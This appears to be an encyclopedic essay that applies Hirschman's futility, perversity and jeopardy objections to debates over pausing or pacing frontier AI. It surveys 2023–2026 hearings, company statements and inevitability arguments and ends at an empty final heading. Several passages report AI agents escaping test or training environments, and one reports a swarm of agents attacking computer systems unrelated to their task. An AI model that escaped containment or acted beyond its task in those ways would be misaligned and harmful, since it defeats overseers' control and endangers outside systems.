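# Futility arguments against AI regulation and the history of technological restraint

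## The three kinds of objection to reform

A futility argument is an objection that a law or reform cannot do what its supporters want. Two other objections usually accompany it: that the reform will make the problem worse, and that it will do too much harm to something else. All three are common in debates about regulating or slowing artificial intelligence (AI). A critic of a law that limits the training of very large AI models might say that developers abroad will train them anyway, that the work will pass to less careful firms, or that patients will wait longer for new medicines. Each claim needs its own evidence, and critics who make all three about the same law may contradict themselves.

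The three kinds of objection are usually called perversity, futility and jeopardy, names that come from the economist Albert O. Hirschman. In *The Rhetoric of Reaction* (1991) he used them to sort two centuries of objections to reform. His main cases are the French Revolution, the vote and the welfare state, and he hardly discusses technology. His scheme still applies to technology because it sorts objections by the effect the objector predicts, whatever the reform.

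The political theorist John Dunn (1991), in *A New Book by Albert Hirschman*, traces Hirschman's project to a Ford Foundation panel on American welfare policy that he joined in 1985, and to his resentment of how persuasive that decade's conservative arguments were. Hirschman took his framework from a 1949 lecture by the sociologist T. H. Marshall, who described Western citizenship as growing in stages: civil rights in the eighteenth century, the vote in the nineteenth, and social and economic rights in the twentieth. In *Two Hundred Years of Reactionary Rhetoric*, a lecture that previewed the book, Hirschman (1988) added that a fierce reaction followed every stage. Public opinion favoured progress, so opponents seldom attacked a reform's goal directly. They endorsed the goal, sincerely or otherwise, but argued that the measure was a bad way to reach it.

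### Perversity, futility and jeopardy

A reform is perverse, in Hirschman's sense, if it worsens the condition it was meant to remedy. A reform that only falls short of its goal or causes harm elsewhere does not qualify.

Hirschman's fullest example is the English Poor Laws, which gave public relief to the destitute. Critics from Defoe to Malthus and Tocqueville argued that if labourers could count on support without working, more of them would stop working and poverty would increase. Parliament acted on this reasoning in 1834 by making the workhouse the only form of relief, and making it harsh enough to deter people from applying. The new system provoked riots, and Dickens attacked it in *Oliver Twist*. Hirschman thinks the experience discredited the perversity argument in England for a long time, which may be one reason the British welfare state later met so little resistance. The argument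 returned in the United States, where Charles Murray wrote in 1984, "We tried to provide more for the poor and produced more poor instead."

A futile reform leaves the problem as it was. On this view, even a change that looks large does not alter the deep structures of society. Hirschman's example is the extension of the vote. The Italian social theorists Gaetano Mosca and Vilfredo Pareto held that a small elite rules under any constitution, so giving everyone a ballot would not change who governs. A hostile review of the book in the magazine Chronicles summarises their claim more strongly, as saying that universal suffrage would strengthen the old upper classes' hold on Italy. That version is close to the perversity objection, which shows how easily a writer can move from one claim to the other.

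In Hirschman's account, someone who argues from jeopardy grants that the reform may work but objects that it would endanger an earlier achievement that people already value. He thought this argument persuades because the gain and the loss seem to be the same kind of thing when a new reform threatens an old one, whereas weighing a reform's benefits against a mix of harms is difficult and subjective. Opponents of a wider franchise in nineteenth-century Britain warned that democracy would endanger personal liberty, and opponents of the welfare state later warned that it would endanger both liberty and democracy. Friedrich Hayek, for example, wrote in *The Constitution of Liberty* (1960) that freedom is "critically threatened" when government has the exclusive power to provide certain services, because it must then use that power to coerce individuals at its own discretion.

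Later writers use the word "jeopardy" more loosely. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2022), in *The rhetoric of reaction redux*, counts danger to any other goal or value, including economic growth. This wider sense is the useful one for technology. One of his examples is Gustave Le Bon, the French psychologist of crowds, who thought it fortunate that the masses had no power when the mechanical loom, steam power and the railways arrived. Le Bon wrote that if democracies had been as strong then as they were in his own day, these inventions would have been impossible or would have come only with revolutions and massacres.

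| Hirschman's term | Predicted effect on the problem | Predicted effect on other goods | His example | Form it takes against a rule on technology |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Futility | None, or too little to matter | Not part of the claim | Universal suffrage leaves the elite in charge | Inevitability argument: the rule will not change whether the technology arrives, or in any way that matters when or how |
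| Perversity | Harmful | Not part of the claim | Poor relief creates more poverty | Backfire argument: the rule will worsen the danger it targets |
| Jeopardy | Possibly good | Harmful | The welfare state erodes liberty | Jeopardy argument: the rule will cost too much in growth, health, security or liberty |

How a critic describes a reform's goal can change which kind of objection they are making. Sunstein points out that perversity and jeopardy tend to merge once the goal becomes abstract enough. If a campaign makes people thinner but unhappier, it put happiness in jeopardy while achieving its goal of cutting calories, but it may have been perverse if the goal was to improve people's lives. One therefore has to specify what a rule is for before testing any of these claims.

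### Can a critic use all three at once?

A critic cannot consistently make both the futility and perversity arguments about the same measure, because a measure that has no effect on a problem cannot also make it worse. Hirschman observed that this is why the two arguments generally come from different critics. In the case of welfare, the arguments conflict over the mechanism as well as the outcome. Murray's perversity argument depends on the money reaching poor people and changing their decisions, whereas the futility argument is that the money goes to administrators and the middle class instead.

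The reviewer in Chronicles disagreed and argued that welfare can be futile and perverse at once. On this account, administrators absorb a good part of the budget, the worst-off get nothing, and the payments that do arrive are large enough to alter behaviour but too small to lift anyone into the middle class. This is consistent only because the two objections apply to different people, since welfare is futile for those it misses and perverse for some of those it reaches. The critic must then estimate how many people fall into each group, and how many the programme simply helps.

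A critic can also reconcile the two objections by applying them to different measures (a weak rule would do nothing and a strict one would backfire) or different periods, or by treating them as probabilities. Suppose someone thinks a rule has a 70 per cent chance of doing nothing, a 20 per cent chance of making things worse and a 10 per cent chance of helping. This view is coherent, and if the possible help and harm are of similar size, it is a sound reason to oppose the rule. But if the help would be five times as large as the harm, the expected benefit is 0.1 × 5 = 0.5 against an expected harm of 0.2 × 1 = 0.2, and the same probabilities favour the rule. Treating the objections as probabilities therefore makes them consistent, but it gives up the certainty that gave the original claims most of their appeal.

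People are often less careful in actual controversies. Sunstein's earlier appraisal of Hirschman in The New York Review of Books gives the example of gun control, whose opponents said that restrictions would increase violence and also that they would have essentially no effect on it. The blog Waggish describes futility as a fallback for when the perversity claim has failed. Switching to futility is legitimate if the speaker openly drops the perversity claim.

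Futility alone is a weak objection because, as Dunn notes, telling people that an attractive action will have no important consequences gives them far less reason to hold back than telling them the consequences will be bad. A futility argument therefore normally needs a claim of harm, and jeopardy naturally provides one by adding that the rule reduces growth or freedom. Futility is more compatible with jeopardy than with perversity, but there is still some tension. A rule that everyone evades completely can do little harm beyond the paperwork it creates. To be both futile and harmful, a rule has to restrict some people severely while leaving the total amount of the restricted activity about the same.

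### Naming an argument does not refute it

Hirschman did not claim that labelling an argument "futility" refutes it. In the Hirschman lecture, he declined to judge the substance of the arguments against welfare and accepted that perverse effects sometimes occur, but he claimed that they are much rarer than the people who invoke them suppose. Unintended consequences come in many kinds, some of them welcome, and the most common bad outcome is probably a side effect that reduces the benefit without cancelling it. For example, seat belts may make some drivers less careful and so cause some crashes, but he thought it quite unlikely that total deaths would rise.

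Most local accounts of Colombia's 1936 land reform law held that it was wholly perverse because landowners had responded by evicting the tenants it was supposed to turn into owners. Hirschman examined the historical record and concluded that the law had accomplished several useful things and that its reputation was undeserved.

Hirschman's general reason for doubting the perversity objection was that officials learn from earlier results and correct a measure that is starting to backfire. He argued that this happens where policymaking is repetitive and incremental. That condition matters for technology, because his argument is much less reassuring about a single large decision that is hard to undo.

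In the finished book Hirschman claimed somewhat more: he wanted to show that the same arguments recur so routinely that we should presume they are frequently faulty. It is fair to doubt how strongly recurrence supports that presumption, since an argument may recur out of habit or because the thing it describes keeps happening. The free-market Mises Review complained that he had classified his opponents' arguments instead of answering them. Dunn, a much friendlier critic, questioned the classification itself. He read Burke's main point about the French Revolution as being that rebuilding the whole state on democratic lines would destroy existing civil rights. That is a jeopardy argument, but Hirschman had classified it as perversity. Dunn thought the mistake mattered because jeopardy applies far more widely and more compellingly in modern politics, and so deserves more careful assessment.

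While writing, Hirschman noticed that reformers had stock arguments of their own, and he added a chapter on them. His later essay in The American Prospect matches them to the original three. Reformers answer the warning that a reform will backfire by saying that disaster is close and any action is better than none. They answer futility by saying that history is on their side and resistance is pointless. They answer jeopardy by saying that all good things go together, so the new reform can only strengthen the old ones. Hirschman thought the first argument was the easiest to give up. The Chronicles reviewer replied that the danger is sometimes real, citing Chiang Kai-shek, who failed to carry out land reform on the Chinese mainland and ended up in exile on Taiwan. The second argument is relevant to any discussion of technology because it has the same structure as the futility thesis. People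 who make either argument appeal to an iron law without showing that a particular choice would be good or bad.

The discovery changed Hirschman's view of his own book. In a foreword to the Spanish edition, *La retórica reaccionaria* (2021), Santiago Gerchunoff recounts that Hirschman tried at the last minute to replace "reaction" in the title with "intransigence", but the American editor refused, thinking the word too strange for the average reader.

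He advised reformers to learn the three objections and look for the real dangers behind them, but to know when to stop looking. He described a memorandum that listed every way a plan to deduct child support from absent fathers' wages might misfire. Fathers might press for abortions, take off-the-books jobs or move to another state under a new identity. He remarked that being able to imagine such reactions is very weak evidence of how often they will occur.

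### Sunstein's reassessment

Three decades later, Sunstein returned to the scheme and proposed testing the claims. He used research on "nudges", measures such as reminders, labels and default settings that steer people while leaving them free to choose. Changing a default sometimes has a very large effect, reminders tend to have a small one, some nudges have no measurable effect, and a few produce the opposite of what their designers wanted. All three objections are therefore right some of the time, but one cannot tell when without evidence.

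One perversity claim he discusses shows how such an effect could work. Employers often enrol staff in a pension plan automatically, at a low contribution of 3 per cent of pay. The legal scholars Ryan Bubb and Richard Pildes argued that this can reduce total saving. Suppose a firm has 100 employees on equal pay. Left alone, 50 join and save 8 per cent each, for a total of 400 units. Automatic enrolment brings in 90, but if all of them stay at the default, the total is only 270. Saving falls by about a third even though participation nearly doubles. Whether this happens in a real firm depends on how many people stay at 3 per cent who would otherwise have chosen more, which researchers can measure.

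Sunstein's most useful observation is that people who call a policy futile usually mean that its effect is small next to the problem, not that it is zero. He imagines an anti-smoking measure that prevents 1,000 early deaths a year in the United States, where smoking causes about 480,000. A critic could easily call a reduction of roughly 0.2 per cent a failure, but at the $10 million per life that Sunstein assumes, the measure is worth about $10 billion a year. The right comparison is between a measure's benefits and its costs, regardless of how much of the problem remains.

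Some objections to reform are hard to test. The behavioural scientists Nick Chater and George Loewenstein argued that modest reforms do harm by drawing support away from ambitious ones. Sunstein calls this the argument from distraction and finds the evidence for it poor, but he concedes that no experiment could settle the question, because history happens only once. Every claim about what a law did or did not achieve has the same problem, because it depends on an estimate of what would have happened without the law.

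### The vocabulary of slowing AI

Proposals to restrain AI differ in what they would require, and the objections apply to them differently. A moratorium is an agreed or imposed stop, either for a set time or until stated conditions are met. Its terms have to specify who stops, what they stop doing (training new models, releasing them or using them) and what would end the moratorium. "Pause" is a looser word for much the same thing, usually a temporary halt to building more powerful systems while people keep using existing ones.

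Pacing means slowing the rate at which AI capabilities improve without stopping development. A government might do this by requiring safety tests before a company trains its next model, or by capping how much computing power the company may use.

Many of these proposals cover only frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. A general-purpose model can write, program and answer questions across many subjects, unlike a program built only to read X-rays. A frontier model may be ordinary a year later, so lawmakers need a measurable stand-in for capability, such as the amount of computation a developer used in training, and they have to keep it up to date.

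Moratoriums and pacing are both meant to gain time by delaying a technology. A critic who calls either one futile has to show that it would not cause a delay or that the delay would make no difference. Showing that the technology will eventually arrive is not enough.

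## How the three objections are used in the AI debate

Speakers rarely say which objection they are making, and one sentence can express all three. "If we stop, China will not" is a familiar American example. It can mean that the danger will come anyway because Chinese developers will build the same systems (inevitability), that a less careful developer will build them first (backfire), or that the United States will lose its military or economic position (jeopardy).

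One could test the inevitability reading by estimating how much later dangerous systems would arrive if only American developers stopped. The delay depends on how far behind Chinese developers are and how much they rely on American research, models and chips, since heavy reliance would slow them down too. John Strand, who owns a computer security firm, made a version of the inevitability argument in TechRadar's *Pacing The Frontier*, a collection of expert comments from September 2026. He thinks limits adopted by one company or country will be hard to maintain until China, the United States and the main AI developers negotiate together, because slowing down only works if each side believes the other will slow down too.

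The backfire reading needs more evidence. The stop has to last long enough for the follower to overtake, and the follower has to be more dangerous than the developer it replaces. Showing that the follower is more dangerous would require comparing safety practices and accidents in both countries, and the American record includes failures. Mascellino (2026) notes in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that by September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had all disclosed incidents in which their models got out of a test environment.

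President Donald Trump's version is about staying ahead of China. He told reporters that the United States was leading and that he wanted to keep it that way, adding that "whoever wins AI, wins", as TechRadar reported. The strength of this argument depends on how much military or commercial advantage a lead of some months brings, and how much of that advantage remains once the follower catches up.

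A made-up example shows how one reading can hold while another fails. Suppose American developers are nine months ahead, and Chinese developers keep the same pace whatever the Americans do. If the Americans stop for six months, they still arrive first, but six months later than they would have and with their lead cut to three months. The inevitability reading is false unless six months make no difference. The backfire reading is also false, but the jeopardy reading has some force. If the Americans stop for eighteen months, the Chinese developers arrive first and the world gains only nine months. The backfire reading then applies too, provided the Chinese developers are less careful.

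All of this assumes that China is free to carry on. If both countries agreed to stop, critics would have to argue that China would cheat or that nobody could detect cheating, and the dispute would then be about verification, meaning checks on whether the parties are keeping the agreement. Trump's opposition seems to extend to this case. In October 2026, despite progress at a summit with China's president, Xi Jinping, he rejected calls to work with China on AI safety, according to The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026).

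### Six Senate hearings

Similar arguments were already common in Congress when it first took up AI legislation. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (Leach, 2026) examines six hearings on AI oversight that a US Senate Judiciary subcommittee held in 2023 and 2024. Leach chose early hearings because, following the political theorist Langdon Winner, she holds that a society has the most freedom to shape a technology before investment and habit fix its form.

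Leach sorted the 21 witnesses by affiliation, then marked passages of one to six lines in 15 hours of testimony and grouped them into themes. Three themes dominated: AI will bring tremendous benefits, AI is inevitable, and American AI companies advance the country's values and interests. The first and third mostly support jeopardy arguments, since they describe what a restrictive law might endanger.

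She attributes the themes to the technology industry, whose representatives she counts as ten of sixteen participants, although she also gives a total of 21. In her list of witnesses, eight people have only a technology-industry label and another five have a present or past tie to the industry, so the industry was strongly represented on any count.

William Dally, chief scientist of the chip designer Nvidia, told the senators, "The AI genie is already out of the bottle." He reasoned that the algorithms are public and anyone can send the software abroad instantly. This is a good objection to a law that tries to recall existing software, but a much weaker one to a limit on training the next frontier model, because that model does not yet exist to be copied, and training it takes a lot of hardware as well as published algorithms. Senator Cory Booker also said "there's no way to put this genie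 in the bottle" and added that AI was "exploding" around the world.

Richard Blumenthal, who chaired the subcommittee, instead predicted that nobody would adopt the pause in AI development that experts had proposed. "I don't think it's going to happen," he said, and he compared the industry to a gold rush with few law enforcers around. His forecast leaves open what a pause would achieve. When a legislator makes such a forecast, it can help bring about the outcome it predicts. Blumenthal did not regard all regulation as hopeless, though, since he was holding hearings on what the rules should be.

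Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, offered the senators a choice between releasing AI systems gradually, so that institutions could adjust, and building a very powerful one in secret and releasing it all at once. He never called AI inevitable, but Leach thinks this choice assumes the technology will arrive and leaves only when and how to decide. Altman's contrast still implies that when and how matter a great deal, which is hard to reconcile with the view that rules about them are pointless.

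Leach finds a tension in how industry representatives described AI. They called it unstoppable, yet also so fragile that anything beyond light regulation might stall it. These claims can both be true, since AI may be unstoppable worldwide while the American share of it is fragile, and Dally did urge the senators to preserve "the U.S. lead". But a critic of regulation who argues this concedes that a national law would slow American companies, and so has moved from the inevitability objection to the jeopardy objection.

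Leach is a committed critic of the industry. She doubts that AI models learn or know anything, agrees with describing "AI" as a marketing term, and predicts that the technology will never live up to its promoters' claims. Readers can reject these views and still accept her account of what the witnesses said. A more important limitation is that she studied only one subcommittee's hearings over two years and gives representative quotations without counting how often each theme came up. Her study therefore shows that people made these arguments to senators, but not how common the arguments were in Congress as a whole.

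### How positions moved between 2023 and 2026

In 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on large-scale technological risks, published an open letter calling for the pause that Blumenthal dismissed. The signatories asked all AI developers to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. Two of Leach's witnesses, the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, had signed it. People can want a pause and still believe that AI could bring enormous benefits. Russell, for example, told the senators that AI able to match people across the board could be worth at least $14 quadrillion.

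In the same year, leading AI companies said they welcomed regulation. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, has traced how this support weakened. Altman told Congress that regulation was "essential", but within fifteen months OpenAI was lobbying against SB 1047, a California bill that would have imposed documentation and review requirements on developers of the largest models. Eight Democratic members of Congress made a jeopardy argument against the bill, writing to Governor Gavin Newsom that they were "very concerned" about its effect on the state's "innovation economy". Newsom vetoed the bill.

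Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, changed his position in the opposite direction. In 2025 he said that he did not advocate a pause and that stopping the technology was "just not possible", because geopolitical adversaries would carry on and investors with trillions of dollars at stake would resist even slight restrictions. The first reason concerns what a pause would achieve, and the second, which is closer to Blumenthal's, concerns whether anyone could enact one. Anthropic had been more open to the idea in 2023, when it wrote that if AI proved extremely hard to make safe, the right response might include halting progress while researchers worked on the problem.

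By the summer of 2026, employees of AI companies were pressing for a slowdown. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that 1,134 of them signed a joint letter in July, *Pacing the Frontier*. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI research. The usual objection about China does not directly apply to this request, because the effort would be international.

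On 12 September, Amodei (2026) took up their phrase in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which called for AI capabilities to improve more slowly. He gave two reasons for changing his mind: AI was increasingly helping to build its successors, and a swarm of OpenAI agents had attacked computer systems unrelated to their task. His plan starts with outside evaluators who work inside each company with access like an employee's, a step Anthropic committed to on its own. Companies in democratic countries would then agree, with their governments' support, on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. Finally, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

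Amodei still thinks the 2023 proposal "made little sense", because nobody could have used the extra time well. The models of that period were too weak to deceive anyone or act coherently in the world, and he compares studying their risks to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. This is an unusual inevitability argument, because he denies that the delay would have made much difference, not that a pause could have delayed AI. He argues that researchers can learn a lot from current models, so a year or two gained now could greatly reduce the danger.

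*AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the four biggest AI developers endorsed a slower pace within nine hours that Saturday. Amodei had warned that everyone, not only Americans, would be in serious danger if China took the lead in AI, and officials in Beijing described the campaign for a slowdown as "fearmongering" from a "Cold War playbook", TechRadar reported. Guo Jiakun, a spokesperson for the Chinese Foreign Ministry, said that confrontation and malicious competition would only disrupt global AI governance. This is a backfire argument against the way Americans were making the case, and it leaves open whether China would accept limits that applied equally to both countries.

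The Trump administration preferred voluntary measures. On 29 September, Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the term Trump had ordered federal agencies to use instead of "artificial intelligence". The signatories agreed, as Mascellino describes, that frontier developers should monitor their models, have an internal team check the monitoring, bring in an outside auditor and have an independent board committee oversee the whole arrangement. None of these measures limits how fast a company may proceed. The accord creates no legal duties, although it leaves room for later laws.

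Trump called the accord "morally binding" and said that the companies should police themselves. *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that the vice president praised the administration for preferring to work with AI companies rather than regulate them. In Basu's *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (2026), Amodei calls the accord only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks presents it as proof that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety.

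Two months later, on 30 November, Amodei and OpenAI published proposals that asked for more, and Google DeepMind joined the calls for strict limits the same day (VandeHei and Allen, 2026, *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*). In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) outlined a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement, and pacing of the frontier. One suggestion is to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next, though how much this would delay AI overall depends on how far AI is driving its own progress.

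In the same essay, Amodei calls stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable". This is consistent with his asking for a slowdown if he means one short enough to fit within the American lead. In the earlier example, he would then accept the six-month stop and reject the eighteen-month one. He argued in September that the United States could keep its lead under coordinated pacing, which he combines with continued export controls against China.

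His reasons for rejecting a pause support "undesirable" more than "infeasible". One is that authoritarian states must not be the first to build powerful AI. This is a backfire argument if he fears that they would be careless, and a jeopardy argument if he fears for liberty. His second reason, that AI has benefits, is also about jeopardy. The third is that developers can build AI safely, and he adds that Anthropic would stop if he no longer believed this. If AI can be built safely, a pause is unnecessary, but that objection is not one of Hirschman's three. On feasibility, the September endorsements weakened his earlier point about hostile investors, but a foreign rival that refuses to slow down is a problem for pacing as well as for a pause.

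OpenAI proposes that developers agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human abilities, and loosen those limits as safety methods improve. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, say it is imperative to keep building smarter AI. But they also write that they would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control of the future, so they evidently do not regard superintelligence as inevitable. They want shared rules so that cautious companies do not fall behind. OpenAI had stopped training and testing its most capable models in September, after an agent escaped from its training environment, and says that stopping came "at a real competitive cost". This is some evidence that a company can stop on its own for a while, but that doing so puts it at a competitive disadvantage. Constantin points out that Altman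 and Brockman do not specify where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

### Critics who distrust the companies

Amodei's November proposals met a "chilly reception" outside Anthropic, according to Terry (2026) in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*. VandeHei and Allen report that Sacks dismissed the proposals as "regulatory capture", meaning regulation that serves the companies it is supposed to restrain.

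Sacks, who chairs the president's council of science advisers, had been making this case since September. Hallas (2026) reports in *David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players* that he told CBS News concern about AI was "becoming a panic". He also suggested that the resignation of Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher, which had set off the latest alarm, was "orchestrated". His policy argument is more substantial. Constantin (2026) reports in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* that Sacks told the two companies to go ahead and slow down if they wished. He objected to their asking for an antitrust exemption "so you can form a cartel", and to an approval process that would displace product liability, under which companies pay for the harm their products cause.

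Sacks thinks the leading companies could decline to build superintelligence, so he is not making an inevitability argument here. Trump opposes slowing down because of China, so he and his adviser disagree on substance as well as tone. OpenAI would presumably reply to Sacks that a company that slows down alone loses ground to the others.

A charge of regulatory capture can support two of the three objections. If companies write rules so weak that the public relaxes while the danger grows, the rules have backfired. If the rules make AI safer but shut out smaller competitors, they have put competition in jeopardy, which is a claim about market concentration. A company's profit motive alone doesn't prove either objection, because a company can profit from a rule that also works.

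Some people who want stricter regulation share some of the same suspicion. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) writes that "nothing about the AI future is inevitable" and that regulation can change what companies find profitable. He believes Amodei is sincere, but notes that Amodei's proposals all happen to benefit Anthropic and that, despite his worries, Amodei has not delayed selling shares to the public.

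Karpf focuses on the embedded evaluators, which Amodei compares to the supervisors who work inside banks. Karpf replies that those supervisors are there only because the government requires them, and that their power comes from the threat of heavy fines. He argues that evaluators who work among Anthropic's staff for a fraction of the pay would eventually apply for jobs there. He expects them to be more like Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that audited Enron before Enron collapsed. Karpf wants a compulsory rule, and he is using a futility argument against a voluntary one. In *There’s a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, Noah (2026) likewise calls Trump foolish for opposing regulation but warns against leaving the solution to Anthropic and OpenAI.

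The AI Now Institute has a different complaint, that concern about future catastrophes has drawn attention away from the harm AI companies already do and from enforcing existing laws against them. This resembles the argument from distraction that Sunstein discussed, and it is just as hard to test.

### Which rule does each objection target?

Many of these objections apply to one kind of rule but are weaker against another. Strand's point about rivals is strongest against a company or country acting alone, which makes it an argument for a treaty. Karpf's objection to voluntary monitoring is a reason to pass a law. The table lists the main subtypes by the rule each speaker was discussing.

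| Kind | Claim | Holder | Target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inevitability | The methods are already public | William Dally | National law |
| Inevitability | Nobody will adopt a pause | Richard Blumenthal | Pause by all developers, voluntary or under national law |
| Inevitability | Limits will not hold while rivals carry on | John Strand | Unilateral rule by a company or country |
| Inevitability | The time gained would have been useless in 2023 | Amodei | Any pause at that time, including one under a treaty |
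| Inevitability | Monitoring fails without government enforcement | Karpf | Unilateral, voluntary rule by a company |
| Backfire or jeopardy | Authoritarian states would build powerful AI first | Amodei | Unilateral pause by democratic countries |
| Backfire | Confrontational calls to slow down disrupt global governance | Guo Jiakun | The American campaign, and through it the prospects for a treaty |
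| Jeopardy | The United States would lose its lead | Donald Trump | Unilateral national slowdown |
| Jeopardy | Regulation would damage the innovation economy | Eight Democratic members of Congress | State law (California's SB 1047) |
| Jeopardy | An antitrust exemption would create a cartel | David Sacks | National law |
| Jeopardy | Concern about catastrophe crowds out action on present harms | AI Now Institute | Voluntary safety measures and national policy |

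## The inevitability argument, premise by premise

People who call a technology inevitable may mean that it will arrive eventually, that it will arrive at about the same time whatever anyone does, or that it will arrive in the same form. A person can accept some of these claims and reject others. Someone might be sure that AI will one day do all scientific research and still think that a law passed in 2027 could delay that day from 2028 to 2031, or could determine whether outsiders can inspect the systems before companies rely on them.

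Most policies can work even if a technology will eventually arrive, as long as they can change when it arrives or what form it takes. A moratorium works if it causes a useful delay, and a safety standard works if it changes what developers build, even without delaying anything. Only a permanent ban has to prevent the technology from ever arriving, and the claim that it will eventually arrive is much easier to defend than the claims that its timing or form is inevitable.

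### Feasibility, gain and control

The usual argument that a technology will eventually arrive has three premises: the technology is feasible, someone would gain by building it, and no one can stop everyone who might try. If these stay true for long enough, somebody will presumably succeed, but the premises don't establish when. To conclude that restraint wouldn't change the date, a critic of regulation has to add that others would take over the restrained developers' work without losing time. The claim that restraint wouldn't change the technology's form needs a further premise, that competition or engineering leaves only one workable design.

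The philosopher Nick Bostrom's technological completion conjecture is the most general form of the case for eventual arrival. As Sandberg explains in *Differential Technology Development*, the conjecture is that if scientific and technological development efforts "do not effectively cease", humanity will obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could provide. One of Sandberg's examples is Charles Babbage's programmable calculator, which Babbage conceived in the 1820s. Engineers had built most of it by 1991, but the workshops of Babbage's day could probably have made the parts precisely enough, so "eventually" can mean a delay of more than 150 years even without a ban.

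The conjecture is about capabilities and leaves open which technologies will provide them. For example, relays, vacuum tubes and transistors can all do the switching inside a computer. The conjecture applies only if development does not effectively cease, so nobody can use it to prove that development will continue. A worldwide ban on one technology would still meet that condition if the rest of science carried on, so the conjecture implies that the ban would eventually fail.

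Neither Bostrom nor Sandberg concludes that policy is pointless. Bostrom proposed "differential technological development", speeding up technologies that reduce risk and delaying those that increase it. Sandberg adopts the idea because the order in which technologies arrive can matter a great deal even if all of them arrive. He sees no strong reason why vaccines had to come after long sea voyages, and thinks the reverse order would have prevented the pandemics that followed European contact with the Americas.

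The premise that someone would gain is closely related to technological determinism, the view that technology develops by a logic of its own and society has to adapt. According to Technology and Society's *Is the AI “Revolution” the Latest Example of Technological Change Driving History?* (2026), most scholars of technology think social choices shape it, but politicians and engineers commonly talk like determinists. The essay's main example is Senator Bernie Sanders, who treats the arrival of AI as settled but its consequences as open. He described AI's transformative impact as something everybody agrees on, then proposed a 32-hour working week with no loss of pay.

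In *On Technological Determinism* (2015), the political scientist Allan Dafoe explained how competition could produce determinism without machines having a will. States and companies that turn down a useful technology lose wars or customers to those that adopt it. Over time, the survivors are mostly adopters or their imitators. Dafoe calls this military-economic adaptationism. He thinks determinism is more plausible for whole societies over long periods than for particular decisions, where people have more choice.

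Dafoe's mechanism is a good reason to doubt that one country could renounce a decisive military technology forever, but a weaker reason to doubt that a rule could delay the technology by two years, because competitive selection takes time. Selection also favours only features that help a competitor win, so competition does not stop a government from requiring a safer design that is nearly as competitive.

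The expected gain from AI is unusually large. In *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) conclude that AI capable of broadly replacing human labour could plausibly make the economy grow about ten times as fast as it does now, and they give about even odds of this happening by the end of the century. They think regulation could prevent it, but generally only with lasting global coordination and perhaps control over many scattered developers. They say this might be infeasible because the incentives are strong and training keeps getting cheaper. Still, they do not regard regulation as futile, since they list uncertainty about how strong it will be among their reasons for not being confident in explosive growth.

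The premise that no one can stop everyone is more plausible over decades than over the next few years, because training costs are falling. If, for illustration, the cost of training a model of a given ability fell by two-thirds every year, a model that costs $1 billion today would cost about $4 million in five years. A government that now has to watch a handful of companies would then have to watch thousands.

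Simultaneous invention is another common support for this premise. Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray both filed papers on the telephone at the US Patent Office on 14 February 1876, and in *Are Inventions Inevitable?* (1922) William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas listed 148 such coincidences. The list is good evidence that stopping one inventor achieves little, but much weaker evidence about laws, which can stop many inventors at once. It also leaves out inventions that people could have made but did not. Sandberg accepts that inventors sometimes reach the same idea when the time is right, but says it is not uncommon for a known idea to wait a long time for the right investment, as semaphore did.

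Sandberg concludes from his survey of past bans that they tend to work when a technology needs large, expensive and visible infrastructure, when few people want it, or when one authority makes and enforces the decision. They tend to fail when people can develop the technology cheaply and out of sight, when the incentives are strong, and when many parties are involved. Frontier AI has features of both. Many companies and governments want it badly, but training it takes enormous data centres. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith argues in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* (2026) that this dependence on computing power from a very specific supply chain gives efforts at restraint significant leverage. He is still fairly pessimistic about restraint in practice, especially between countries.

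The same dependence affects whether rivals would lose time. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) argue in *How to pace the US frontier* that slowing American companies would also slow Chinese ones. Chinese companies would have worse algorithms to steal and less capable American models to distil, which means training their own models on the American models' outputs. If so, Chinese developers would fall behind their original schedule, and the claim about timing partly fails even for a rule that applies only to American companies. How far it fails depends on how much Chinese progress comes from copying, for which they give no figure.

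### The unilateralist's curse

A technology can also spread when nobody is racing and everyone means well. Bostrom, Sandberg and the philosopher Thomas Douglas described this problem in *The Unilateralist's Curse* (2016). They imagine scientists who accidentally create an airborne form of HIV. Most think the discovery is too dangerous to publish, but one disagrees and makes it public by mentioning it at a conference.

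The danger increases with the number of people who can act alone. Suppose that releasing a certain model would be a mistake, and that each developer able to release it has a 10 per cent chance of wrongly judging it safe. With one developer, the chance of a mistaken release is 10 per cent. With ten who judge independently, it is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65 per cent, even though no developer is more careless. If release required at least six of the ten to agree, the chance would fall to about 1 in 7,000.

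Real developers read the same research and share many of the same blind spots, so their errors are not independent and both figures would be less extreme. The curse supports the premise that no one can stop everyone, since good intentions will not stop the most optimistic developer. But rules can reduce the problem, either by limiting how many developers can act alone or by requiring a joint decision, so the curse does not show that restraint is hopeless.

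### Katja Grace's replies

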